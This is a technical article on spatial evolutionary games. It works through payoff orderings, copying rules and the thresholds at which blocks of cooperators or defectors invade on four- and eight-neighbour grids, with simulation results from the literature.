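# How cooperators and defectors invade each other on a grid, and why some invasions need a particular arrangement

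## Games on a grid: payoffs, copying rules and what counts as an invasion

A spatial game models how behaviour spreads through a population whose members interact only with their neighbours. Players sit on the cells of a grid. Each one plays the same two-person game with every neighbour, adds up the payoffs, and from time to time copies a neighbour's strategy, usually that of a neighbour with a higher score. Spatial games belong to evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies become more or less common without assuming that players reason their way to the best choice. Copying is commonly interpreted either as learning from a successful player or as a player dying and being replaced by another's offspring, as Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) explain in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, and the arithmetic is the same for both.

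The simplest version has two strategies. A cooperator always gives a neighbour a benefit b at a cost c to itself, where b is larger than c. A defector never gives anything. An invasion happens when one strategy spreads into the other's cells, either from a small patch or from one side of a border.

Suppose cooperators fill the lower half of a large grid and defectors the upper half, with b = 3 and c = 1, and each cell plays the four cells that share a side with it. A cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, so it receives 9, gives up 4 and scores 5. The defector facing it receives one benefit and gives up nothing, so it scores 3. Farther from the border, cooperators score 8 and defectors 0, but their neighbours are all of their own kind, so they have nothing new to copy. The next cell to change must therefore be on the border, and it will probably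 be a defector's, since 5 beats 3. A lone cooperator among defectors gives up 4 and receives nothing, while each of its neighbours scores 3, so its cell is the one likely to change.

Each player's payoff depends on who its neighbours are, so rearranging the players can change their payoffs even when the numbers of cooperators and defectors stay the same. For the same b and c, cooperators can therefore gain cells in one arrangement and lose them in another.

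### The payoffs and the three games

Any game of this kind has four payoffs, written R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. With the b and c above, R = b − c, P = 0, T = b and S = −c, so T > R > P > S, the ordering that defines the prisoner's dilemma. A player gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each get less than two cooperators.

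The snowdrift game swaps the last two payoffs, so T > R > S > P. *Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert 2004) explains the name with two drivers trapped on opposite sides of a snowdrift. If both shovel, they share the work and each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, both get home, but the shoveller bears the whole cost and gets b − c. If neither shovels, both get nothing. The best reply is therefore to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. Biologists know the same game as hawk–dove.

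In the stag hunt, R > T and P > S, so the best reply is to do what the other player does. Both strategies are therefore locally dominant, meaning that players in a region filled by one strategy earn more than a lone newcomer playing the other would earn there.

Adding the same number to all four payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change their order. Researchers use this freedom in several ways to set R = 1 and P = 0 or to reduce the game to a single parameter. In the table, r is the cost ratio, which equals c/b in the prisoner's dilemma and c/(2b − c) in the snowdrift game.

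| Version | T | R | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, b and c | b | b − c | −c | 0 |
| The same, scaled to R = 1 and P = 0 | 1/(1 − r) | 1 | −r/(1 − r) | 0 |
| The same, scaled to R = 1 and S = 0 | 1 + r | 1 | 0 | r |
| T alone | T | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Snowdrift game, b and c | b | b − c/2 | b − c | 0 |
| The same, scaled to R = 1 and P = 0 | 1 + r | 1 | 1 − r | 0 |

The second row often appears as T = 1 + q and S = −q. Hauert's tutorial gives q as c/b, but *Game theory and physics* (Hauert and Szabó, 2005) gives c/(b − c), which is correct. For example, with b = 3 and c = 1, dividing the payoffs by b − c = 2 gives T = 1.5, so q is 1/2, not 1/3. The cost ratio r = c/b equals q/(1 + q).

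The version with T alone is a different game that no choice of b and c reproduces, so a threshold in T has no equivalent in r. In the game with b and c, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains c against either kind of opponent, whereas with T alone the switch gains T − 1 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, call the T-only game the "weak" prisoner's dilemma and place it on the line between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. The T-only game goes back to the grid model that Nowak and Robert May published in 1992 and is still in use. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026), for example, varies T from 1 to 2.

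Papers also use the same letters for different quantities. Fu and colleagues write u for c/b and v for c/(2b − c). Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, writes u for T − R and v for S − P. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal use u for the mutation rate. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, use b for the payoff usually written T.

### When everyone meets everyone

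The benchmark for every result on a grid is the well-mixed population, in which any two players are equally likely to meet. The standard tool for studying it is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share changes at a rate equal to that share times the difference between the strategy's payoff and the population's average payoff.

Let x be the share of cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of people, so both collect xb on average, and cooperators alone pay c. The population average is x(b − c). The equation becomes

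dx/dt = x[(xb − c) − x(b − c)] = −c·x(1 − x),

which is negative for every x between 0 and 1. The benefit b has dropped out altogether, so no benefit, however large, can save the cooperators. With c = 1 and a start at 99% cooperators, their share falls to a half after about 4.6 units of time and to 1% after about 9.2. EvoLudo's *Well-mixed populations*, part of a website of interactive simulations, runs the same 99% start, and the cooperators die out there as well.

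In the other two games, cooperators and defectors earn the same when the share of cooperators is x = S/(S + T − 1), with R = 1 and P = 0. In the snowdrift game this share is 1 − r, and the population settles there because cooperators earn more below it and defectors earn more above it. In the stag hunt the share is a tipping point. With T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, cooperators take over if they start above one half, and defectors take over if they start below it.

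### Two grids

On the four-neighbour grid (the von Neumann neighbourhood), a cell plays against the four cells that share a side with it. On the eight-neighbour grid (the Moore neighbourhood), it also plays against the four that touch it at a corner. Most simulations join opposite edges of the grid so that no cell sits at a boundary.

The choice of neighbourhood affects the speed and shape of an invasion. According to *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002), a strategy on the four-neighbour grid needs at least twice as long to cover a distance diagonally as along a row; on the eight-neighbour grid, the top speed is the same in all directions. The choice also affects how many cells influence a cell's next strategy. That strategy depends on the neighbours' scores, which depend on the neighbours' own neighbours, so 13 cells matter on the four-neighbour grid and 25 on the eight-neighbour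 grid. With two strategies, 25 cells have more than 33 million possible configurations.

In some models, including Szabó and Tőke's, each player also plays itself. This adds R to every cooperator's score and, when P = 0, nothing to a defector's, so thresholds are higher with self-play than without it.

### Rules for copying

The border at the start, with 5 for the cooperator and 3 for the defector facing it, shows how the rules differ.

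Under the copy-the-best rule, every player takes the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours, and keeps its own on a tie. The border defector has a cooperating neighbour that scores 5, so it becomes a cooperator. The border cooperator has a cooperator behind it that scores 8, so it doesn't change. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) contrasts this deterministic rule with the others in common use, which are all random.

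Under a gentler rule, a player picks one neighbour at random and copies it with a probability proportional to the payoff gain, but never copies a neighbour who scores the same or less. Fu and colleagues divide the gain by the number of neighbours times T − S, which keeps the probability at or below 1. Here the divisor is 16. The border defector picks the cooperator one time in four and then switches with probability 2/16, so its overall chance of switching is about 3% per update. The border cooperator still cannot switch. EvoLudo uses a variant in which all the neighbours compete for the cell at once.

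The Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics, allows mistakes. A player again picks a random neighbour and copies it with probability

W = 1/(1 + exp(−g/K)),

where g is the neighbour's score minus the player's own and K is the noise. With K = 1 a gain of 2 gives W ≈ 0.88 and a loss of 2 gives W ≈ 0.12, so now the cooperator can also be the one to switch. As K shrinks towards zero, players always copy a better neighbour and never a worse one. As K grows, W approaches one half and payoffs cease to count, which leaves the voter model, a process in which cells copy random neighbours whatever the scores. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) applies the rule on a four-neighbour grid, with 1/K set at 10.

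In death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty cell, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. Nowak and colleagues define fitness as 1 + w × payoff, where w is the intensity of selection. Under weak selection, w is close to zero, so payoffs change the chance of being copied only slightly. If w = 0.1 and the border defector dies, the cooperator next to the gap has fitness 1.5, the two defectors beside it 1.3 each and the defector behind it 1, so a cooperator fills the cell with probability 1.5/5.1, or 29%. If the border cooperator dies instead, a defector fills its cell 21% of the time. The dead player's own score doesn't count in this rule, but *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the name "death-birth" for a rule in which the player itself competes along with its neighbours.

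Birth-death updating reverses the order. One player is chosen from the whole population to reproduce, with probability proportional to fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. At the border, the two facing players therefore compete directly, at odds of 1.5 to 1.3.

The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) points out that the choice among these rules generally does not change the outcome in a well-mixed population. On a grid, the choice does affect the outcome. In Hauert's simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators persisted over a small range of payoffs under copy-the-best, but could hardly persist when players copied in proportion to score.

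The copying rules also limit the rescaling in the table. Adding a constant to every payoff changes what happens under death-birth updating. Multiplying the payoffs changes what happens under the Fermi rule, so a threshold for that rule means little without K and the payoff units. For example, if all the payoffs at the border are halved while K stays at 1, the defector copies the cooperator it has picked with probability 0.73 instead of 0.88.

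### All at once or one at a time

Under synchronous updating, all players collect their payoffs and then all copy at the same time. Under asynchronous updating, a single random cell revises its strategy, and the next cell to revise faces the changed grid. A time step then usually consists of as many updates as there are cells, so each cell gets one turn per step on average.

When the border is straight and all cells update together under copy-the-best, the whole front row of defectors turns cooperator at once and the border moves up one row, still straight. If one of those defectors updates first, it becomes a cooperator that sticks out from the border. The defectors on either side of it now have two cooperating neighbours and score 6, more than the 5 scored by the cooperators they face, so they stay defectors. Under a rule that compares a player with one random neighbour, those cooperators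 can even turn defector.

EvoLudo shows this on a larger scale with a broad, straight stripe of cooperators, at a cost ratio close to the one at which cooperators die out. Defectors cannot break through the straight edge and cooperators expand from it, but unevenly. The edge becomes ragged, defectors get in, and small clusters of cooperators split off and wander.

The difference may be smaller over the long run than these pictures suggest. Hauert tested both kinds of updating on 51 × 51 grids across a wide range of S and T. The final share of cooperators differed surprisingly little, though one-at-a-time updating tended to lower it and to smooth out abrupt changes. Randomness in the copying rule had a much larger effect. The runs were short, with 24 generations for the grid to settle and 24 for measurement, and Hauert warns that a grid can take far longer to settle near abrupt changes.

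### Four meanings of success

"Cooperators invade" can mean at least four things, and authors do not always say which.

A patch may survive without growing. On the four-neighbour grid with copy-the-best and T between 1 and 2, Hauert found clusters of cooperators with purely diagonal edges that never change, even at payoffs where a square block cannot grow. These clusters disappear with the slightest randomness.

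Fu and colleagues place a small square of cooperators in the middle of a grid of defectors and count the invasion as successful if cooperators reach the edge of the grid. They call the share of successful runs the "survival probability", although a patch that survived without reaching the edge would not count.

Cooperators can advance along a straight border and still fail to spread from a small patch. With b = 3 and c = 1, a straight border advances under copy-the-best, but a two-by-two block of cooperators on the same grid vanishes in one round, because each cooperator in it scores 2 and each defector beside it scores 3.

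Finally, a strategy may take every cell. Cells change strategy only at the borders between strategies, so without mutation a uniform grid stays uniform. The chance that a strategy takes the whole grid from a given set of starting cells is its fixation probability. A strategy can also stop growing well before that. In the runs of Fu and colleagues, cooperators spread across the grid but left strands of defectors inside their territory, and the cooperators' share then levelled off. With mutation, no strategy takes over permanently because the lost one keeps coming back, so Nowak and colleagues compare the strategies' average shares over the long run.

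## Blocks of cooperators and blocks of defectors when everyone copies the best neighbour

The grid model that Nowak and May published in 1992 combines the copy-the-best rule with synchronous updating. It has no randomness, so the payoffs and the starting configuration determine every later state. A reader can work out the result for a small patch by hand.

On the eight-neighbour grid, with R = 1, S = P = 0 and no self-play, T is the only free parameter. A cooperator scores 1 for each cooperating neighbour, giving a whole number from 0 to 8, and a defector scores T for each cooperating neighbour. Copy-the-best depends only on which score is higher, so as T rises, the way the grid evolves can change only where one of the defectors' possible scores passes one of the cooperators'. Between T = 1 and T = 2 this happens at ten values: 8/7, 7/6, 6/5, 5/4, 4/3, 7/5, 3/2, 8/5, 5/3 and 7/4. Two runs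 from the same start at T = 1.61 and T = 1.66 are therefore identical in every cell and every round.

### Cooperators among defectors

A lone cooperator scores 0 while each of its eight neighbours scores T, so it becomes a defector in the next round whatever the value of T.

In a two-by-two block, each cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3. The highest-scoring defectors are the eight that share a side with the block, which each touch two cooperators and score 2T. If T is below 3/2, the cooperators score more, so all twelve defectors around the block become cooperators, and the block grows to a square of 16 cells, then 36, and so on. If T is above 3/2, every cooperator borders a defector that scores more than any cooperator, so the whole block disappears in one round. Nowak (2006) works through this case and the larger squares in *Spatial Games*.

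In a three-by-three block of cooperators, the centre cell has only cooperators around it and scores 8, the cells in the middle of each side score 5, and the corner cells score 3. The highest-scoring defectors are opposite the middle of a side, where they touch three cooperators and score 3T. The result depends on how 3T compares with the cooperators' scores.

The block grows if 3T is less than 5, which means T is below 5/3. The twelve defectors along its sides each touch a cooperator that scores 5, and they copy it. The four defectors diagonally outside the corners each touch only one cooperator, which scores 3, and they also touch defectors that score 2T, so they switch only if T is below 3/2. When T is between 3/2 and 5/3, the block therefore grows only along its sides, and the nine cooperators become 21, a five-by-five square without its corner cells. The next two rounds bring the number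 to 37 and then 61.

If T is between 5/3 and 8/3, so that 3T is between 5 and 8, the block doesn't change. The defectors outside don't copy the cooperators that score 5, because 3T is higher. The eight outer cooperators all touch the middle one, whose score of 8 is the highest among their neighbours. If T is above 8/3, the outer cooperators turn defector, and the middle one does the same in the next round. Such a high T is outside the usual prisoner's dilemma, in which T is below 2 so that two players do better by cooperating than by taking turns to exploit each other.

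Above 5/3, the larger block needs its middle cell to survive. A two-by-three rectangle has no cell surrounded entirely by cooperators, and its best cooperators score 5. It grows below 5/3, as the larger block does, but above 5/3 all six cooperators become defectors in one round.

The same condition applies to a long straight border as to the side of a block, because a border cooperator touches five cooperators and the defector facing it touches three. For any payoffs, cooperators advance if 5R + 3S is greater than 3T + 5P (Nowak and Sigmund, 1999, *Games on Grids*). *Topological traps in evolutionary games* uses the margin 5 − 3T to measure how fast a block grows. Under copy-the-best, however, the side of a block moves forward one row per round whenever the margin is positive, and stops when the margin reaches zero.

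### Defectors among cooperators

A lone defector with eight cooperating neighbours scores 8T. Its neighbours score 7 and the cooperators one ring further out score 8, so for any T above 1 all eight neighbours copy the defector. In the resulting three-by-three block, the defector in the middle scores 0 because all its neighbours now defect. The defectors in the middle of each side touch three cooperators and score 3T, and those at the corners touch five and score 5T.

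The cooperators that touch the block score 5, 6 or 7, depending on their position. Each of them also touches a cooperator further out that scores 8. The block can therefore grow only if 5T is greater than 8, that is, if T is above 8/5. In that case all 16 cells around it become defectors at once, and the block becomes five by five.

Below 8/5 the block has three possible fates:

- For T between 7/5 and 8/5 it freezes. The corner defectors outscore the best cooperator they touch, which has 7, and the others have a corner defector to copy.
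- For T between 6/5 and 7/5 the corners turn cooperator, which leaves a cross of five defectors. In the next round the four arms of the cross also turn, and the single defector that remains starts the cycle again.
- For T below 6/5 all eight outer defectors turn cooperator at once, so the patch alternates between one cell and nine.

The defector in the middle survives in every case. In the full block it touches only defectors, so it has no cooperator to copy. In the cross it touches four cooperators, but they score 5 and the arms beside it score 5T, so it stays a defector. Cooperators can therefore contain a patch of defectors this small but cannot remove it.

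### Two runs, at T = 1.55 and T = 1.62

At T = 1.55 a two-by-two block of cooperators disappears, because each cooperator earns 3 and neighbouring defectors earn up to 3.10. A three-by-three block grows along its sides, where the middle cooperator earns 5 and the defectors next to it earn at most 4.65. It does not grow at its corners, where the cooperator earns 3 and nearby defectors earn 3.10. A three-by-three block of defectors neither grows nor shrinks. Its corner defectors earn 7.75, so they do not copy the cooperators next to them, which earn at most 7. The cooperators around the block do not switch either, because each has a cooperating neighbour that earns 8. Cooperators can therefore invade from a block of nine cells, but defectors cannot invade from any small patch.

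The nine cooperators must be in the right arrangement, though. If they are in a single row, none scores more than 2, while the defectors alongside the row score up to 4.65, so all nine cooperators are gone after one round. Nine scattered cooperators also disappear after one round.

At T = 1.62 the three-by-three block of cooperators behaves in its first rounds as it did at 1.55, because 5 is still greater than 4.86. But the corners of a defector block now earn 8.10, slightly more than any cooperator can, so defectors can invade too. Starting from one defector in a large field of cooperators, the number of defectors changes as follows.

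| Round | Defectors | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | single cell |
| 1 | 9 | three-by-three square |
| 2 | 25 | five-by-five square |
| 3 | 41 | seven-by-seven square with a notch two cells deep in the middle of each side |
| 4 | 81 | nine-by-nine square |

The notches appear in the third round because a defector scores 8.10 only at a corner. The five cooperators around each corner become defectors. In the middle of each side, out of reach of the corners, a defector scores 4.86 and faces cooperators that score 5, so it becomes a cooperator. In the fourth round the defectors on either side of a notch each touch five cooperators, so they also score 8.10 and the notches close. In the fifth round the corners of the large square gain 20 cells while its sides lose 20.

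Nowak describes cooperators as winning along straight lines and losing along irregular boundaries. Both strategies do better with more cooperating neighbours, and a protruding corner gives a cooperator fewer of them and a defector more. A cooperator at the corner of a square of cooperators has only three, while a defector at the corner of a square of defectors has five. *Games on Grids* describes squares of cooperators that expand at the corners and shrink along the sides, but these counts imply that squares of defectors do so instead.

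Only blocks of cooperators can keep growing when T is below 8/5, and only blocks of defectors can when T is above 5/3. Both can when T is between these values.

### Kaleidoscopes

As the run at T = 1.62 continues, the pattern of defectors grows more intricate. Its outline returns to a square in every round whose number is a power of two, while clusters of cooperators inside it move, collide and break apart. Nowak found that cooperators make up about 30% of the cells inside the growing pattern. The rule treats all directions alike, so a pattern that begins with the symmetry of a square keeps it. On a grid of limited size, the pattern eventually reaches the edges, or meets itself if the edges are joined, and produces a new symmetrical picture every round. *The spatial dilemmas of evolution* (Nowak and May, 1993) calls these sequences "evolutionary kaleidoscopes".

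In the same range, a three-by-three block of cooperators in a field of defectors also grows into a figure of similar complexity. For T between 3/2 and 5/3, one arrangement of ten cooperators, which Nowak calls a "walker", travels across a field of defectors without growing. When two walkers collide, they can form a patch that expands in all directions.

A kaleidoscope needs both a symmetrical start and a rule without randomness, and is of limited scientific interest according to EvoLudo. The same window also produces disorder, or "chaos", from starts without any symmetry. May's 1994 lecture *Necessity and Chance* defines deterministic chaos by its extreme sensitivity to the starting conditions, which makes a process unpredictable in practice even when its rule is known. A finite grid cannot be chaotic for ever, because it has a finite number of configurations. One of them must eventually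 recur, and without randomness the grid repeats itself from then on.

Wu, Fu and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity*, followed one kaleidoscope to its final cycle. They used the version with self-play on a 99 × 99 grid with fixed edges, starting with a single defector at the centre. The grid reached the cycle in round 1,016,833,950 and from then on repeated a sequence of four configurations in which 16 clusters of six cooperators rotated in a field of defectors. These 96 cooperators made up about 1% of the 9,801 cells, whereas Nowak and May had estimated a share of 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 32%, from a very large symmetrical pattern.

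The 32% applies to a growing pattern, or to a grid so large that nobody will see it finish, while the 1% is where one particular grid ended after a billion rounds. The time a grid takes to reach a cycle depends heavily on its size. From irregular starts, Wu and colleagues found cycles within hundreds to thousands of rounds on a 20 × 20 grid, but a 30 × 30 grid generally took several million to tens of millions. At 40 × 40 they had found no cycle after 100 million rounds.

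The borders between clusters become very long in this game. The simulations in *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games* (2017) are consistent with a border of fractal dimension 2, the dimension of a filled area. The length of such a border grows in proportion to the area of the grid, so the share of cells on the border does not shrink as the grid gets larger.

### Self-play and the cost of cooperating

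Nowak and May's original model included self-play, which gives each cooperator an extra point and shifts the thresholds as the table shows. The last column gives the same comparisons, in terms of the cost ratio r, for the game with a benefit b and a cost c and no self-play.

| Event on the eight-neighbour grid | Scores compared, T alone | T, no self-play | T, with self-play | r, no self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
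| Two-by-two block of cooperators grows | 3 and 2T | below 3/2 | below 2 | below 1/8 |
| Straight side of cooperators advances | 5 and 3T | below 5/3 | below 2 | below 1/4 |
| Three-by-three block of cooperators survives | 8 and 3T | below 8/3 | below 3 | below 5/8 |
| Lone defector takes its neighbours | 8T and 8 | above 1 | above 9/8 | any r |
| Corners of a defector square advance | 5T and 8 | above 8/5 | above 9/5 | above 3/8 |

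With self-play, a border cooperator scores 6 and a border defector scores 3T. The defector at the corner of a defector square scores 5T, which must exceed 9 for the defectors to advance. Both sides can therefore advance when T is between 1.8 and 2, the range that most descriptions of the 1992 model give. Wu and colleagues confirm that without self-play the range is 8/5 to 5/3.

Nowak and Sigmund write that the model's main results do not depend on details such as self-play. This holds for the window's existence, but less so for small patches. Without self-play, a two-by-two block of cooperators dies anywhere in the window, and growth takes a larger patch of a different shape. With self-play, each member of the two-by-two block scores 4 and the best-scoring defector next to it scores 2T, so the block grows for every T below 2. A three-by-three block then grows at its corners as well as along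 its sides.

The cost of cooperating has a larger effect, because it eliminates the window. In the game with b and c, a cooperator on the eight-neighbour grid loses 8c per round whoever its neighbours are. A straight side of cooperators then advances if 5b − 8c is greater than 3b, which requires r below 1/4. The corners of a defector square advance if 5b is greater than 8b − 8c, which requires r above 3/8. No value of r satisfies both conditions, and between 1/4 and 3/8 neither the straight side nor the corner moves.

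When R = 1 and P = 0, the window is 8/5 < T < 5/3 + S, so it closes once S falls to −1/15. Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, report that the T-only game has the same qualitative properties on a grid as a prisoner's dilemma with a sucker's payoff below zero, at least when that payoff is very close to zero. The limit of −1/15 gives an idea of how close it has to be for kaleidoscopes.

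The threshold of 1/4 for a straight side appears in simulations of the game with costs. In *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation*, McAvity, Bristow and colleagues (2011) studied players who can tell groups of neighbours apart by a visible mark. Their baseline had only one mark, which reduces the model to ordinary cooperators and defectors. On a 200 × 200 grid, about 90% of players cooperated when r was below 1/4. Cooperation declined as r rose further and was gone above r = 1/2, although a complete three-by-three block of cooperators could have survived up to r = 5/8.

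### Fundamental clusters

The calculations suggest that we can forecast the outcome on the whole grid from what happens to a small isolated block, without simulating the whole grid. Hauert developed this idea in *Fundamental clusters in spatial 2×2 games* (2001). In his later survey of the games on a grid, he concludes that the final mixture of strategies depends largely on what happens to a single three-by-three block of one strategy in a field of the other.

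On the eight-neighbour grid, a block of cooperators can grow if its side can advance. With R = 1 and P = 0, a cooperator on the side earns 5 + 3S and the defector beside it earns 3T, so the condition is T < 5/3 + S. On the four-neighbour grid, the block can grow if its corner can advance. A corner cooperator has two cooperating and two defecting neighbours, and the defector beside it has one cooperating neighbour, so the condition is T < 2 + 2S. With a benefit and a cost, both conditions become r < 1/4, where r is the cost divided by the benefit.

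Hauert compared these lines with the outcomes of the 51 × 51 simulations. When 20% of the cells started as cooperators, the level of cooperation changed roughly along the lines, and the change was clear under copy-the-best. When 80% started as cooperators, the lines were mostly hidden. This makes sense because a few cooperators start in isolated patches that have to grow, while many cooperators already occupy large regions. The 80% start also produced many three-by-three blocks of cooperators that persisted without growing, which raised the final level of cooperation on the eight-neighbour grid. Like the diagonal-edged clusters on the four-neighbour grid, these blocks did not survive when the copying rule was slightly random.

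The shortcut tests only a block of cooperators, so it also misses what a block of defectors can do in the meantime. The cooperators' block passes the test at both T = 1.55 and T = 1.62, but at 1.62 the corners of any defector square also advance, and cooperators no longer hold most of the grid. Forecasting the T-only game therefore requires both thresholds, 8/5 and 5/3.

### Four neighbours

On the four-neighbour grid with S = P = 0, cooperators along a straight border score 3 and the defectors facing them score T, so the cooperators always advance in the usual range of T. In a two-by-two block, each cooperator scores 2, so the block converts the eight defectors beside it whenever T is below 2 and becomes a four-by-four square without its corners. The defector at each missing corner touches two cooperators and scores 2T. In the next round the sides of the square advance again, and the cooperators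 next to the missing corner then score 3. The defector there becomes a cooperator if T is below 3/2 and otherwise remains a defector. According to Nowak, clusters at T between 3/2 and 2 still grow horizontally and vertically and form a network that resembles railway lines.

A lone defector scores 4T, takes over its four neighbours and becomes a cross of five. Each arm of the cross touches three cooperators and scores 3T, while a cooperator with no defecting neighbour scores 4, so the cross freezes if T is below 4/3 and spreads if T is above 4/3. The corner of a defector square touches only two cooperators and would need T above 2 to advance. Defectors on this grid therefore advance from narrow tips rather than from square corners, as they do on the eight-neighbour grid.

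Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, made such comparisons for every kind of cell that can occur at a border, defined by its strategy and its number of cooperating neighbours, and worked out which kinds can take over which. They used R = 3. The results below are for P = 0, with their payoffs divided by 3 so that R = 1.

| T | What happens at the border | Long-run picture |
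|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4/3 | Cooperators take defectors that touch one or two cooperators; defectors that touch three cannot advance | Cooperators in the majority, in large and nearly still regions |
| 4/3 to 3/2 | Cooperators take the same cells as before, but defectors that touch three cooperators advance | Cooperators in the minority, in clusters that keep growing and splitting |
| 3/2 to 2 | Cooperators take only defectors that touch one cooperator | Cooperators in small clusters |

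Nowak reports kaleidoscopes on the four-neighbour grid for exactly the middle range. Aydogmus has since used the same grid to chart chaotic patterns across the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. Schweitzer and colleagues also tested their classification by starting from a single three-by-three block of cooperators on a 40 × 40 grid, with P = 0.17 in the rescaled payoffs. At T = 1.17 the block grew into a regular, stationary pattern with cooperators in the majority. At T = 1.30 it grew at first, then broke up into smaller clusters, which also grew and broke up.

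Their tables also show that cooperators can never eliminate defectors this way. A defector with four cooperating neighbours always outscores every cooperator, so once it is enclosed it spreads again in the next round. Defectors can eliminate cooperators from any starting arrangement, but only if the payoff P for mutual defection is high enough that a border defector with a single cooperating neighbour outscores a cooperator with four. This requires T + 3P > 4, which means P must be above 2/3 within the usual limits on T.

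For payoffs between those at which defectors always win and those at which clusters of cooperators survive, the shape of the border determines whether defectors invade. Suppose R = 1, S = 0, T = 1.7 and P = 0.5, and cooperators fill the lower half of the grid. A defector on the straight border scores 1.7 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.2. That is more than the 3 of the cooperator facing it but less than the 4 of the cooperator behind, so the border does not move. If the border has a single step, one cell high, the defector in the angle of the step touches two cooperators and scores 2 × 1.7 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.4, more than any cooperator on the grid can score. Both cooperators it touches become defectors, which puts more defectors in the same position. Schweitzer and colleagues found that a straight border lasts forever at these payoffs, but any departure from it eventually lets the defectors invade.

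The condition for this is T + P > 2. Nowak and Sigmund write in their survey that defectors took over above the same line, T + P = 2, in simulations that Lindgren and Nordahl published in 1994. The most common textbook payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, lie exactly on this line when divided by 3 to make R = 1. Before scaling, a defector with two cooperating neighbours and a cooperator with four both score 12.

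## Random starting mixtures: which shapes survive and decide the outcome

In the contests above, each patch started alone in a uniform field. A random mixture contains patches of many shapes packed close together, so stray cooperators raise the scores of defectors next to nearby patches. The simulations in *Topological traps in evolutionary games* show which patches survive in these conditions. Each cell of a 100 × 100 eight-neighbour grid starts as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability, and all cells then follow copy-the-best together, with S = P = 0. The table gives the average share of cooperators after 99 rounds, over 1,000 runs for each value of T.

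| T | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.945 |
| 1.30 | 0.903 |
| 1.55 | 0.883 |
| 1.60 | 0.430 |
| 1.65 | 0.209 |
| 1.67 | 0.0002 |
| 1.80 | 0.00005 |
| 2.00 | 0.000008 |

Even at low T, cooperators do not take the whole grid, because lines of defectors one cell wide remain between their territories. A defector in a straight line touches six cooperators and scores 6T, more than the 5 of the cooperators beside it, so it doesn't switch. Those cooperators also touch a cooperator that scores 8, so they don't switch either if T is below 4/3. Above 4/3, the line widens to three cells, the cooperators take back the outer two in the next round, and the cycle repeats.

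### Why cooperation collapses between 1.55 and 1.67

The steep part of the decline contains two of the break points from the block contests, 8/5 and 5/3. The fate of a patch with an uneven edge changes at 8/5. If a defector replaces one cooperator in the straight side of a large block, it touches five cooperators and scores 5T. Each of those five also touches a cooperator that scores 8, so none of them switches when T is below 8/5, and all of them copy the defector when T is above it. Most patches in a random mixture have dents like this, unlike a filled rectangle.

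*Topological traps in evolutionary games* describes the collapse as "kinetic", meaning that it comes from a shortage of places where growth can start, not from a weakening of the best shape. A lone three-by-three block still grows at T = 1.66. At lower T, most growth starts from patches of other shapes, but these shrink or stop from about T = 1.60 upwards. By the paper's estimate, the number of patches from which cooperation can spread falls about a hundredfold. The few that remain have not filled the grid by round 99. At T = 1.66, an average run ended with about 65 clusters of cooperators, all still changing.

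The paper also attributes the delay to slower growth as T nears 5/3. That part of the explanation is weak, because an undisturbed side still advances one row per round, so a single undisturbed block would cross a grid 100 cells wide in about 50 rounds. The delay must therefore come from the defectors, which can also advance once T is above 8/5.

According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, the two kinds of advance eventually balance in this range, at a share of cooperators that doesn't depend on the starting mixture. Most of the runs at T = 1.65 had probably not reached that balance, since their shares had a standard deviation of 0.14 around the average of 0.21, and settled grids of 10,000 cells would hardly differ so much. So 0.21 is the average at round 99 and may not be the long-run level. At T = 5/3 the word "kinetic" no longer fits, because the sides of every block stop advancing.

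The 0.43 at T = 1.60 may not hold at nearby values of T. Since 1.60 is exactly 8/5, a defector that touches five cooperators ties with a cooperator that touches eight, and a lower-scoring player next to both could copy either. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, found an isolated value of this kind at T = 1.4, which is the break point 7/5. Their runs at 1.3999 and 1.4001 gave different results from their run at 1.4.

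### What survives above 5/3

When T was above 5/3, the only cooperators left were in filled rectangles at least three cells wide. At T = 1.67, about 77% of these were three-by-three blocks, and most of the others were three by four. The average share of cooperators, 0.0002, amounts to only two cells per grid because there was roughly one surviving block for every four or five runs, and most runs ended with none.

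A half-and-half start contains many more blocks than that. The chance that a given three-by-three square starts full of cooperators is 1 in 512, so a grid of 10,000 cells begins with about 20 such squares. An isolated block would survive, but nearly all of these disappear because there are stray cooperators nearby. If a defector beside the block touches five cooperators in all, counting the strays, it scores more than 8 and takes over the outer cells of the block. A block survives only if the cells around it are almost free of cooperators in the first few rounds.

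The share of cooperators falls again at 7/4, where a defector touching four cooperators begins to outscore a cooperator touching seven, and at 2, where that defector ties with a cooperator touching eight.

### Stars on random networks

The same paper repeated the runs on a random network of 10,000 players with eight links each. Two neighbours of a player are rarely neighbours of each other there, so compact blocks cannot form. The shape that survives is a star, made up of one cooperator, the hub, and its eight cooperating neighbours, the leaves. Each leaf scores only 1, less than the defectors it touches, but it stays a cooperator because it also touches the hub, which scores 8.

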